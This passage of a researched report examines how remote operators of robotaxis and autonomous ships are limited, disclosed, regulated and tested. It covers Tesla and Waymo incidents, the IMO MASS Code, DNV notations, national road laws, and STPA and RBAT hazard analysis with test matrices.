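All five crashes happened below the 10 mph cap. The cap probably kept the damage small, but it didn't help the operators see where they were going. The two faster crashes happened with a safety monitor and no passengers in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In the July crash, the monitor reported minor injuries, according to *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

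The July and January crashes raise questions about what the operators can see and how much delay they face, the researcher Noah Goodall told WIRED in *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. Delay is an unlikely explanation for the crash in Dallas, because a car moving at 0.4 mph covers only 9 centimetres in half a second. It seems more likely that the camera didn't show the corner of the car, or didn't make it clear how close the next object was.

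Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because the reports contain only crashes. The crash rate depends on how many times Tesla's operators have taken control, which Tesla doesn't disclose. Five crashes in 1,000 interventions would be a rate of 0.5%, but five in 50 would be 10%, which would be alarming even at walking pace.

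Electrek also compares the Houston crash with the situation Waymo built its 2 mph tool for. The speed is the same, but Waymo's tool is meant to move a car off a fast road, where it could be hit from behind. A car on a dead-end residential road can usually wait for someone to fetch it.

### Whether advice is safer than driving

Most of the companies argue that their staff can do little harm because the automation makes the final decision. Aurora goes further and says that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request, since it can pull off the road by itself. The incidents above partly support the argument.

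When remote staff only give advice, the car's collision avoidance keeps working, so a wrong answer should lead to a crash only if the automation also misses something. A car's own sensors can plausibly detect a fence, a barricade, an SUV and a dumpster, so an onboard veto might have prevented four of the five Tesla crashes, but perhaps not the fifth, because the stump was hidden.

However, the veto can leave a car stuck. A car may need help because its software won't enter a narrow gap, and if the software can overrule the operator, it may block the same move again. With such a veto, the car in Dallas might have stayed between the concrete mixer and the SUV until somebody arrived. Tesla has in effect accepted a few scrapes to avoid sending people out. This may be a reasonable trade at 1 mph in an alley, but it is harder to defend at 9 mph.

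The veto is much weaker when the agent misjudges what a sign or signal means. In Austin, the agent wrongly told the car that a rule did not apply, and the car had no collision to avoid that might have made it reject the advice. The same could happen with a police officer's hand signal or a closed road. Remote advice also has no speed cap. After the agent's answer, the Waymo car returned to normal driving on a road with a 35 mph limit. A car at 35 mph has about twelve times the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph, Tesla's top speed for remote driving. If the automation also fails to notice a child, bad advice can therefore do more harm than bad remote driving at that speed.

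One advice error against five driving errors is not enough evidence that advice is safer. Waymo has a far larger fleet than Tesla, and probably far more remote sessions, which makes the comparison look better for advice. But an operator who drives into a fence produces a crash report, while an agent's wrong answer usually leaves no public record. The Austin error became public because the bus had cameras and the NTSB was already looking into similar incidents.

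Advice is probably safer for avoiding obstacles, but there is little reason to think it is safer for obeying traffic rules. Companies that rely on the automation's veto could test it by sending their cars wrong answers, on a closed course or in simulation, and counting how many the cars reject. Waymo writes that it checks with every software release that the system refuses unsafe paths as designed, but it doesn't mention testing with wrong answers to the car's questions.

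### The dispute over disclosure

Markey's main complaint is that no company would reveal how often its remote staff intervene. The table lists what else was missing from the public letters, where each company's staff work, and what qualifications they need. Some companies later gave Markey's office more information, including delay figures.

| Company | Location of staff | Main qualifications | Missing from the letter, besides frequency |
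|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US licence, five years of driving, clean record | delay, incidents, internal policies |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence, experience of remote operations | incidents, internal policies |
| Motional | Las Vegas | about 60 days of training; nearly all hold US licences | delay, internal policies |
| Nuro | United States | US licence, clean record | cities, incidents, internal policies |
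| Tesla | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California | US licence for three years, clean record | delay, incidents, internal policies |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | local licence, five years of clean driving, a test for each task | incidents, internal policies, vehicles per assistant |
| Zoox | United States, several centres | driving licence, background and record checks | delay, cities, incidents, internal policies |

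Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Nobody has published error rates that would show whether the longer shift leads to more errors.

Waymo withholds the frequency of requests to remote staff because it regards the figure as a trade secret and considers the raw number immaterial, since its software resolves most requests by itself. The second reason has some merit, but it supports publishing a more useful figure, such as the proportion of answers that change what a car does, which Markey also requested. May Mobility adds that companies' figures wouldn't be comparable, which is probably true, but a common definition would solve that problem.

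Motional came closest to disclosing how often its remote staff intervene. It says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that this share has fallen to about 6%. Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the figures show that the mix has changed but not whether people intervene less often. It was also the only company to state outright that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. According to Markey's report, its cars typically operate with a person on board to supervise, so this record is easier to achieve than it sounds.

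Waymo answers the wider criticism by saying it has opened itself to outside checks. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme, visiting a site for several days and assessing whether the work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo reports that it passed. It also claims that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The audit is useful evidence that the limits exist in practice, and the crash figure, if it holds up, matters more to passengers than anything about remote staff. But neither measures how often an agent gives a wrong answer. In *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who directs a programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo had not had a great recent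 record of transparency with its data.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's use of remote staff and is preparing a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

The most telling gap in the companies' answers to Markey concerns incidents. He asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo declined on 17 February, citing confidentiality, five weeks after one of its agents gave a wrong answer in Austin. The NTSB made the error public two weeks after that refusal. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March. By then its operators had driven into the fence and the barricade, but the public learned the details only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports.

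## What laws and ship classification rules require

The limits that robotaxi companies described to Senator Markey are mostly company policy, which the companies can change. Laws and classification rules are harder to change, but few list the commands a remote operator may give. Many require only that a competent person can step in.

### The status of the MASS Code

The most detailed rules for ships are in the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and the full text is an annex to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code is non-mandatory under paragraph 1.2.4, and its provisions use "should". A flag state, the country whose flag a ship flies, can still make compliance with the Code a condition of approving a ship.

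The Code applies to individual functions, even when people on board handle the rest (paragraph 2.3). It could therefore apply to a fully crewed cargo ship if someone ashore runs the engine. It does not cover passenger ships, so it would not apply to the autonomous ferries planned for the Lavik–Oppedal route.

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of its code for autonomous ships by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date for now.

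In the meantime, governments are supposed to gather operating experience in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise this phase, so the committee will take it up at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). That session should also produce a reporting template and decide what to ask of IMO's specialist sub-committees.

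DNV, a classification society, sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) points out that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. IMO could therefore set binding rules for remote operators while there is little evidence about how well the rules work.

### What the Code means by a mode of operation

In the Code, a ship's "mode of operation" describes whether its functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board (paragraph 4.22). This is different from an operator control mode. Two crewless ships could be in the same mode of operation even if one's shore operator may only change its route and the other's may steer it.

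The Code does not define ISO's four control modes. It does define monitoring, but as the use of measurements and analysis to understand the condition of the ship and its systems (paragraph 4.23). Paragraph 8.7.4 mentions "direct or supervisory control" without defining either term, although writers use "supervisory control" in several incompatible ways.

A ship may change its mode of operation between phases of a voyage. The company's Concept of Operations, a document that describes the ship and how people will operate it, has to set out the procedures and criteria for each change (paragraph 8.6.1). For every mode, the company should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs and supervises them, and where those people or systems are (paragraph 8.6.2). These items do not include the commands that each operator may give.

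Control modes that limit operators would fit naturally into the task allocation summary, which divides the work between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The flag state should be able to judge the operators' expected workload from this summary (annex 1, paragraph 2.4).

A flag state can also write a limit into a certificate. Each certificate for a remote operation centre (ROC) comes with a record of "all operational restrictions on the ROC" (paragraph 5.3.3.2). IMO's examples are geographical limits and the number of control stations. If the record allowed a centre's operators to change a ship's plan but not steer it, the company could not simply let them steer later. But the Code does not require a company to propose such a limit.

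### Commands that the Code restricts

A few provisions restrict commands directly. Under the most important one, if voyage planning is autonomous or remotely operated, the navigation system should not be able to use or modify a plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct (paragraph 16.4.1.1). MUNIN's front-line operators could change a voyage plan from their desks, but under the Code they would first need the captain's approval, assuming that the captain is the ship's master.

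Once the master has approved the plan, the ship may deviate from the route within predefined limits, but it should alert the master if circumstances call for a larger deviation (paragraph 16.4.4). In the earlier example of the fishing boat, steering a few dozen metres to one side would probably fall within those limits, but diverting to another port would not.

This affects how a company can use tactical control. With a narrow allowance for deviation, the operator must call the master about every encounter with another ship, while a wide one lets the operator and the automation handle most encounters without the master. Whoever sets the allowance therefore decides much of what the front-line operator can do, although it looks like a technical setting.

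The ship should also have a means of preventing remote or automatic activation of equipment that an authorised person on board is operating or servicing (paragraph 24.2.7). A good procedure can't fully replace this technical limit, because an operator ashore may not know that an engineer has a hand inside a pump.

### The master and the remote operators

Every ship under the Code should have a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene (paragraph 8.7.3). Paragraph 14.2.1 adds several conditions:

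- If there are crew or other people on board, the master should be there too.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.
- A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

These conditions would change MUNIN's procedure for entering port, in which a crew boards a ship that the shore centre has been running. Command would have to pass from the captain ashore to a master on the ship once the crew was aboard.

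Under chapter 21, a crewless ship should be able to take survivors on board, look after them and let them communicate with an ROC. Read literally, paragraph 14.2.1.12 would then require a master on the ship, because it requires one whenever anyone else is on board. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, since a ship in mid-ocean has no way of getting a master.

The Code does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for. But the master should receive alerts at all times (paragraph 13.3.9) and would also have to approve changes to voyage plans. A master with as many ships as MUNIN's captain may be able to manage this in mid-ocean, but not if several ships are approaching ports at once.

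The duty to be able to intervene applies to everyone "responsible for managing MASS operations" (paragraph 8.7.1). Under paragraph 8.7.2, they should also always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions.

The duty therefore falls on each person responsible for managing the ship, not just on the operation as a whole. But the Code recognises different levels of responsibility among remote operators (paragraph 14.4.2), and it requires a navigation override only at locations from which somebody can control navigation (paragraph 16.5). So a company could probably keep a desk used only for monitoring, provided that the person there isn't responsible for managing the ship and somebody who is can act in time. A strict flag state might still refuse to approve this arrangement.

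The Code gives no figure for how long "in time" is. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control (paragraph 8.7.4). This is the same idea as the rule that the response deadline, T_DL, must be longer than the maximum response time, T_MR, but the Code defines neither quantity. A company could satisfy the wording with either a calculated deadline or a general assurance that its operators respond quickly, but the flag state would need the calculated deadline to know when an operator may safely look away.

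IMO states in paragraphs 14.2.2 and 14.4.2 that remote operators should have at least the level of qualification required by STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training. They also need additional training in remote operations and familiarity with the particular ship. These provisions are firmer than the wording quoted earlier from paragraph 14.1.2, that seafarer training standards "may be considered" for ROC roles. The gamers in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues would not qualify, although as a group they did no worse than the navigators.

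Delegations still disagreed about how far rules written for a ship's bridge should apply ashore. The Code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the bridge or part of the engine room (paragraph 14.1.3). According to the IMO, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience with such centres to decide this. The committee has left more specific training guidance to the experience-building phase and binding standards to a later stage.

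### Remote operation centres

An ROC should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates (paragraph 5.3.1), so MUNIN's planned centre would need 100 certificates for its 100 ships. Each ship's flag state, or an organisation that state recognises, issues the certificate. If the ships flew ten different flags, ten governments would have some influence over how the same control room works.

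The Code sets no ratio of ships to operators. Each flag state issues a document setting the minimum staffing for its ship. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, which every flag state involved has to approve (paragraph 5.9.4). If one state accepts six ships per operator and another only three, the plan has to meet both limits, perhaps by giving the second state's ships to separate operators.

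Adding ships can reopen the approval. Under paragraph 6.4.2, for example, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind an ROC's approval for one ship before the centre takes on a second. Massterly has similarly added ships in steps. This caution seems sensible because the evidence for any particular number of ships is weak, but it means a company can't know in advance how many operators it will need.

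Several of the centre's duties would help investigators check whether operators stayed within their limits. Systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions (paragraph 9.10). The centre's storage should be tamper-proof (paragraph 18.2.2). Thirty days is enough after a collision, because someone will request the data immediately, but it may be too short if operators have been exceeding their authority for months before anyone notices.

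If somebody breaks into a centre's systems, a separate mechanism should shut down the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another location, such as a second centre or its own bridge (paragraph 12.4.3). The compromised centre may reconnect only after somebody has confirmed that it is secure.

### Transfer, override and fallback

Paragraph 18.2.5 covers the transfer of control between control stations, centres and the ship. The two sides should be able to synchronise all necessary information, and the ship and the ROC should both show clearly where control is. Control should not be lost during the transfer, and transfer should still be possible when a control station has failed.

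A centre that followed these provisions would be much less likely to repeat the error that caused the drone crash near Nogales, where the pilot switched consoles after a failure and unintentionally cut off the engine's fuel. But the Code doesn't specify how to prevent such an error. It has no equivalent of the checklist item for matching the levers, and it doesn't explicitly require the receiving operator to accept control before the other operator releases it.

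The Code also states that "control cannot be exercised at multiple locations at the same time". Like Rødseth and Wennersberg's similar rule, this must apply to each function separately, because paragraph 8.6.2 lets a company assign functions to people in different places.

The Code defines overriding a system as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation (paragraph 4.28). The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, be independent of the system it controls, and give control immediately (paragraph 16.5). The provision on overrides covers remote navigation as well as automation, so people on a ship's usable bridge should be able to take the helm from an operator ashore. It also makes it difficult to require two people's approval during an emergency, so the captain would have to approve direct control in advance.

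The company should define each fallback state in advance (paragraph 4.12), assess its risks and be able to test how the ship enters and leaves it. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need several independent fallback states, and it should notify its operators when it enters one (paragraph 8.4). Entering a fallback state is one possible response to a lost or degraded connection (paragraph 17.2.9).

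The Code therefore allows both MUNIN's plan to stop a ship that loses contact and Porathe's alternative of letting it do whatever carries the least risk. If the fallback fails, the company must activate a contingency plan (paragraph 8.5).

Paragraph 9.6.2 blurs the distinction between a degraded state and a fallback state. It uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance after a failure, while paragraph 8.3.3 treats a system that has left its design domain as "degraded" as long as the ship as a whole can continue within its envelope. If a company followed the usage in 9.6.2, its ships might enter fallback every time a spare radar failed. Operators would then see so many fallback alerts that they might start to ignore them.

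### DNV's notations and competence standard

A classification society can add a notation to a ship's class certificate to show that the ship meets a particular set of its rules. DNV's AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships took effect on 1 January 2025, more than a year before IMO adopted the Code. They cover equipment on board, the remote operation centre and the connection between them, according to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*.

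IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping* lists what the notations distinguish:

| Part of the notation | Options |
|---|---|
| Function | navigation, engineering, operational, safety |
| Mode of operation | remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy, full autonomy |
| Location of control | onboard, off-ship, hybrid |

DNV's *AROS Class Notations* gives the example AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC). Going by the options above, this notation describes a ship whose navigation system offers decision support and supervised autonomy, with control shared between ship and shore. DNV allows more than one mode for a single function, and the same ship can have a different notation for its engineering systems.

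This is more informative than a single autonomy level for the whole ship. It also separates how much the automation does from where the people are, which the MASS Code combines under "mode of operation". But the letters don't show what a particular operator may do. Two ships under supervised autonomy could have the same notation even if one company lets its front-line staff take the helm and the other reserves it for a captain.

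Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, argue that earlier projects had to rely on case-by-case assessments, which led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and a lot of extra engineering work. This is plausible, but DNV has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the alternative. The notations don't replace government approval. DNV describes its role under its older guideline, DNV-CG-0264, as a third-party verifier supporting the flag state. That guideline and the Code's approval process start from the same IMO circular on alternative designs, so much of the documentation should be usable for both.

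DNV also has a competence standard for people in remote control centres, DNV-ST-0324, and a recommended practice for certifying them, DNV-RP-0323. Both date from 2021 and are voluntary. The seafarers' training convention was written for people on ships, and the DNV documents partly make up for its lack of rules for remote operators. A company could use such a certificate to decide who may have direct control, but it would still have to decide when, because the certificate would show only that a person is able to do the job.

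### Road rules in Germany

Road rules are mostly national, and governments are revising them quickly, so readers should check the current text before relying on any detail below. Germany's rules distinguish most clearly between giving permission to an automated vehicle and driving it.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it puts itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping in the safest place it can reach. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving function, in which case the vehicle again brings itself to a safe stop. The supervisor must also contact the passengers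 when the vehicle is in a minimal-risk condition.

The Act also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and enter the minimal-risk condition. This makes the principle behind the onboard check described earlier a legal duty. The duty might not have prevented the error in Austin, where a Waymo agent wrongly answered a question about a school bus, because the agent supplied a fact rather than a manoeuvre. The software would have had to recognise the danger despite that answer.

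The rules set no specific response time and no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor. The vehicle has to indicate early enough that it needs a decision, and since it can wait in a safe state, a slow supervisor mainly causes delay. The rules are stricter about qualifications, with a 2022 ordinance requiring a driving licence and technical training, such as an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. This seems demanding for someone who approves detours, and it would exclude most of the staff that US robotaxi companies describe.

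A separate ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025, allows remote driving for a five-year trial period. A trained person at a control station drives the vehicle and is legally its driver. Companies need approval for the vehicle and for the area where they use it. Tesla remotely drives stuck cars as a last resort, which would be closer to remote driving under this ordinance than to technical supervision, even at 10 mph. Waymo's ordinary remote assistance would be closer to technical supervision.

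### California, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

California's 2018 rules for driverless vehicles defined a remote operator as a person who has the right class of licence, is not in the driver's seat, monitors the vehicle and can communicate with its passengers. Under the definition, the remote operator "may also" be able to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal-risk condition, so a company could choose whether to let its remote operators drive. In a later revision of the rules, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separate categories for remote drivers and remote assistants, which would allow different requirements for each.

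AB 1777, a 2024 state law, sets one of the few response times in these rules. From July 2026, emergency officials can message a company to mark an area its vehicles must avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. This is a strategic command to many vehicles at once. The law sets no deadline for a remote assistant to respond when a car requests help.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle is travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This excludes remote driving. It also excludes a car whose remote operator must be ready to brake at any second, even if that operator almost never does. The equivalent of a ship's operator assisted mode would therefore not count as self-driving, because the automation must be able to cope without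 an immediate human response.

For journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle, the Act requires a licensed company, called a no-user-in-charge operator, to detect and respond to problems. It does not list permitted remote commands or set a staffing ratio. Ministers can set detailed requirements in regulations, and they planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027. British companies will therefore not know the limits on their remote staff until the regulations and licence conditions are ready.

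A UN working party approved the draft of the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The regulation relies mainly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service. If a vehicle depends on remote help to be safe, the manufacturer must account for that in the safety case. The regulation covers vehicle approval, so national traffic law still decides who may assist or drive vehicles remotely.

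### How the rules compare

| Rules | Remote actions allowed | Who may perform them | Response time or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | those the flag state approves; changes to the voyage plan need the master | operators qualified at least to the seafarers' standard | "ample time"; staffing set for each ship |
| DNV's AROS notations | depends on the mode for each function | competence standard available, voluntary | not shown in the notation |
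| Germany, technical supervision | approving or specifying manoeuvres, switching off automated driving | technically qualified supervisor | request must come early enough; no fixed ratio |
| Germany, remote driving | driving in an approved area | trained remote driver | one driver for each vehicle being driven |
| California, 2018 rules and AB 1777 | monitoring and communication, optionally driving | licensed remote operator | two minutes to redirect a fleet |
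| UK Automated Vehicles Act | left to regulations and licences | staff of a licensed operator | no figure in the Act |
| UN draft regulation | left to the safety case and national law | left to national law | no figure |

Only the German rules on technical supervision limit the ordinary operator's commands in a way that resembles an operator control mode. Under these rules, the supervisor has roughly tactical control, and steering requires a different legal basis. The MASS Code limits particular commands, such as changes to the voyage plan, but leaves decisions about the helm to the company and the flag state.

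The Code mainly requires that a competent person be able to intervene, and California's 2018 definition took a similar approach. Such rules prevent a company from leaving a vehicle without anyone to help it, but they still allow the company to give every operator full control. A rule that everyone responsible must be able to override the system even encourages this.

The UN draft leaves the most to the company's own safety argument, and the British Act leaves the question to later regulations. This flexibility is useful while the evidence is so thin, because a legislator who fixed a ratio of six ships per operator or a delay of 300 milliseconds today would probably get it wrong. But outsiders may never see the limit, since a safety case can contain trade secrets and the robotaxi companies have already refused to publish much less sensitive figures.

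Under the MASS Code, changing the Concept of Operations means repeating the affected part of the risk assessment (paragraph 6.4.2) and can require a new survey of the ship or the centre. This makes it difficult to drop a limit in the Concept of Operations unnoticed. Limits that exist only in a company's internal procedures do not have this protection, although operators may not notice the difference.

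## How mode limits are tested and approved

A company that writes a limit into its Concept of Operations must convince the ship's flag state that the limit works. A limit can fail by allowing a command it should block, or by blocking a necessary one. Engineers usually list how each command could lead to an accident, then write tests from the list.

### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards caused by poor control, including those in which no component breaks. Thomas (2020) sets out four steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each one could happen.

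The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command "take direct control" for the cargo ship in the narrow channel, where the operator has tactical control and only the captain may steer.

| Problem | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The captain takes control while the automation is steering safely around the fishing boat, and interrupts the turn | The screen shows the automation's current manoeuvre next to the takeover button |
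| Not given when needed | Nobody takes control although the ship's planned course crosses the net | The operator must call the captain as soon as an obstacle is missing from the plan |
| Given too late | The captain accepts control after the response deadline, T_DL, when the ship is already braking | The ship cancels the old offer and makes a new one |
| Held too long | The captain keeps control of the ship while dealing with another one | An alarm sounds if nobody is using the controls |

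Leveson and Thomas also count stopping too soon as a problem, for example if the captain lets go before the automation has accepted control.

The description of an unsafe control action has to include its context. In *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), JASA, a Japanese association for embedded systems, recommends using the Handbook's five parts as a template: source, type, control action, context and hazard. In the example, the captain (source) gives (type) the command to take direct control (control action) during a safe avoiding manoeuvre (context), which could cause a collision (hazard). Without the context, every takeover would count as unsafe, and if a company banned direct control in response, nobody could steer around the net.

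Analysts then ask why a captain would take control at the wrong time. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes including delayed feedback, conflicting control actions and missing communication with another controller. For example, the captain's video might be five seconds old, the operator might be changing the ship's plan at the same moment, or the operator might not have mentioned the floats.

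The diagram of who controls what can also show weaknesses in a control room's tiers. If several people can each stop the ship directly, they can act quickly, but each may assume that someone else will. A chain of command, as in MUNIN's design, makes responsibilities clearer but takes longer.

Safety analyses have often left out remote operators. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies STPA to a car that can drive itself under certain conditions. It identifies remote operation as an important source of unsafe control actions, but concentrates on the car's surroundings and does not examine human control errors further. At sea, Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which STPA was the only method analysts had used with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore.

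### How RBAT treats human intervention

EMSA hired DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which is meant to help national authorities analyse and approve early designs for autonomous ships. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023) suggested the tool to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.

*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's 19 steps. Analysts rate each scenario by how severe the worst outcome would be, how often the ship is exposed to the conditions that make it possible, and how effective the safeguards are. They don't estimate how often the initial failure happens, because this is very hard for software errors.

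RBAT uses guidewords similar to STPA's four problems and adds "not followed/rejected". The added guideword covers a command that the receiving system ignores while working as intended, for instance because the system must be in a particular state to accept it. Mode limits are designed to reject commands in this way, so analysts should check whether each refusal could cause an accident.

A control function that can detect and recover from some of its own faults starts with an effectiveness rating of "moderate". Each independent safeguard raises the rating by one level, to "medium", "high" and so on. Human intervention can count as a safeguard if the person can detect the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. The means of detection must also be independent of whatever has failed.

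The independence rule prevents analysts from counting one operator's possible actions as separate safeguards when they all depend on the same information. An operator might be able to order the ship to hold position, steer it by joystick or shut down its thrusters. If the operator can detect a problem only through the camera, these count as one safeguard, because an operator who misses the problem will take none of these actions.

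In an example by Kvinnesland and colleagues, a ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. They describe three safeguards:

- The ship's collision and grounding avoidance system detects the danger, and the automation turns away or holds position.
- An operator notices the danger on the camera, radar or chart and intervenes.
- An operator responds to a grounding alarm from the electronic chart, and the automation holds position if the operator does not react within a set time.

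The alarm is not counted, because a single fault could disable both the alarm and the avoidance system. The other two safeguards give a rating of "high", and the remaining risk is "medium".

The fishing net example shows that the rating depends on the kind of supervision. The net sets off no alarm, so an operator whose job is to respond to alarms doesn't count as a safeguard, and the rating stays at "moderate". An operator whose job is to watch this ship continuously could notice the floats, which would raise the rating to "medium". If that operator is only allowed to monitor, the safeguard should count only if someone with more authority can act before the ship reaches the net.

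RBAT has no direct way of assessing one operator overseeing several ships, but analysts can check whether a safeguard still works when another ship needs attention. If an operator has to watch two ships continuously as they enter port at the same time, the operator's intervention may not qualify as a safeguard for either ship. The company could stagger the arrivals or design the ships so that they need help only when an alarm sounds.

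The method has two weaknesses for testing mode limits. Analysts use their own judgement to either accept or reject a safeguard, so an operator who responds in time in 90% of cases could get the same credit as one who does so in 99.9%. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a more detailed analysis of the operator's actions if there is doubt. The method also counts operator error as an initial cause only if a person performs the function under analysis. Analysts could therefore overlook a captain who takes over a ship that was sailing safely, unless they list steering from shore as a separate function.

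EMSA lists reports from 2022 and 2023 on tests of RBAT with specific ship concepts. These tests evaluate the method and don't show that operators on real ships would intervene in time.

### A proposed database of hazards

If every company analyses its control centre from scratch, each will discover many of the same hazards. Neurohr and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a database that would let companies reuse earlier analyses. The database is still a concept, and they have not yet filled it by analysing a real centre.

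The database would group hazards by whether they come from data communication, the interface, the human operator, or limits of the intended design. The last group covers hazards that arise when everything works as specified but the specification is inadequate, such as a screen that gives too little warning that its data are old. Analysts would record in general terms their findings for one ship and centre, then start from them when analysing the next pair.

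Such a database might have helped before the drone crash near Nogales, because nearly two years earlier a similar drone's engine had stopped after a change of consoles. But Neurohr and colleagues model a centre with only one control station, and they would need to add handovers between consoles to cover this kind of accident.

They also compared 15 methods for finding the hazards. In their preliminary judgement, only STPA, fault trees, HAZOP (structured brainstorming based on guidewords) and Bayesian networks cover all four categories or could be extended to do so. They rate RBAT as not covering the human operator and suggest combining it with a method that does. They did not compare how many hazards each method would find.

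### A test matrix for the modes

The matrix below shows how a ship might respond to six classes of command. Each cell is a test.

| Command | Monitoring | Strategic control | Tactical control | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Set a new destination or a rule for the fleet | refuse | accept | refuse | refuse |
| Change one ship's waypoint, speed limit or passing distance | refuse | refuse | accept | accept |
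| Turn the rudder or set the thrust | refuse | refuse | refuse | accept |
| Order the ship into its fallback state | refuse | accept | accept | accept |
| Switch to another mode without permission | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Several of these cells are policy choices. Here, a captain in direct control can also change the ship's plan, to mark the net on the chart before handing control back. A company that wants everyone to have a stop button would let operators in monitoring mode order the fallback state, and would then have to write "accept" in that cell and test the ship against it.

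Testers need to check the 11 cells marked "accept" as carefully as the 13 marked "refuse", since a ship that ignored every command would pass all the refusal tests. They should also send each forbidden command straight to the ship, bypassing the operator's screen, because removing a button from the screen doesn't prove that the ship would reject the command.

If a ship has separate controllers for navigation, machinery and cargo, and commands can come from a desk, the situation room or the bridge, there are up to 24 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations to test. A computer can run all these tests after every software update.

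The matrix assumes that one person sends one command over a working link. The next table covers situations where this is not true.

| Situation | What the testers do | What the ship should do |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous commands | send opposite rudder commands from the desk and the situation room | obey only the current controller, and tell the other sender why it refused |
| Stale messages | delay one rudder command by 0.9 seconds and another by 1.1, with an age limit of 1 second | execute the first and not the second |
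| Lost communication | cut the link in each direction separately, then in both, in every mode | follow the plan for that mode, and discard queued commands when the link returns |
| Expired permission | let permission for direct control run out during a turn | warn the captain, but let them steer until somebody else or the automation accepts control |
| Transfer during an emergency | freeze the first operator's console halfway through a handover | let the captain take control without a release, or enter the fallback state when T_DL expires |

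Testers should run the simultaneous-command test many times, because the result may depend on which message arrives a few milliseconds earlier. They should also repeat the stale-message test with the ship's clock set two seconds slow, and check that the ship detects the mismatch with the sender's clock.

Tests of lost communication should take place where stopping is hardest, such as in a channel with a strong current. For road vehicles, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) links where remote operation is allowed to whether the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state.

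Testers can derive further tests from a diagram of the control software. The diagram by Rødseth and colleagues has four states for the automation: idle, navigating, waiting for an operator to take over, and fallback. Testers can test each transition between these states. The hardest case is probably an operator who accepts control just as the deadline, T_DL, expires. Testers can send the acceptance a tenth of a second before the deadline, then a tenth of a second after, and check that the ship has exactly one controller each time.

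### Testing whether people follow procedures

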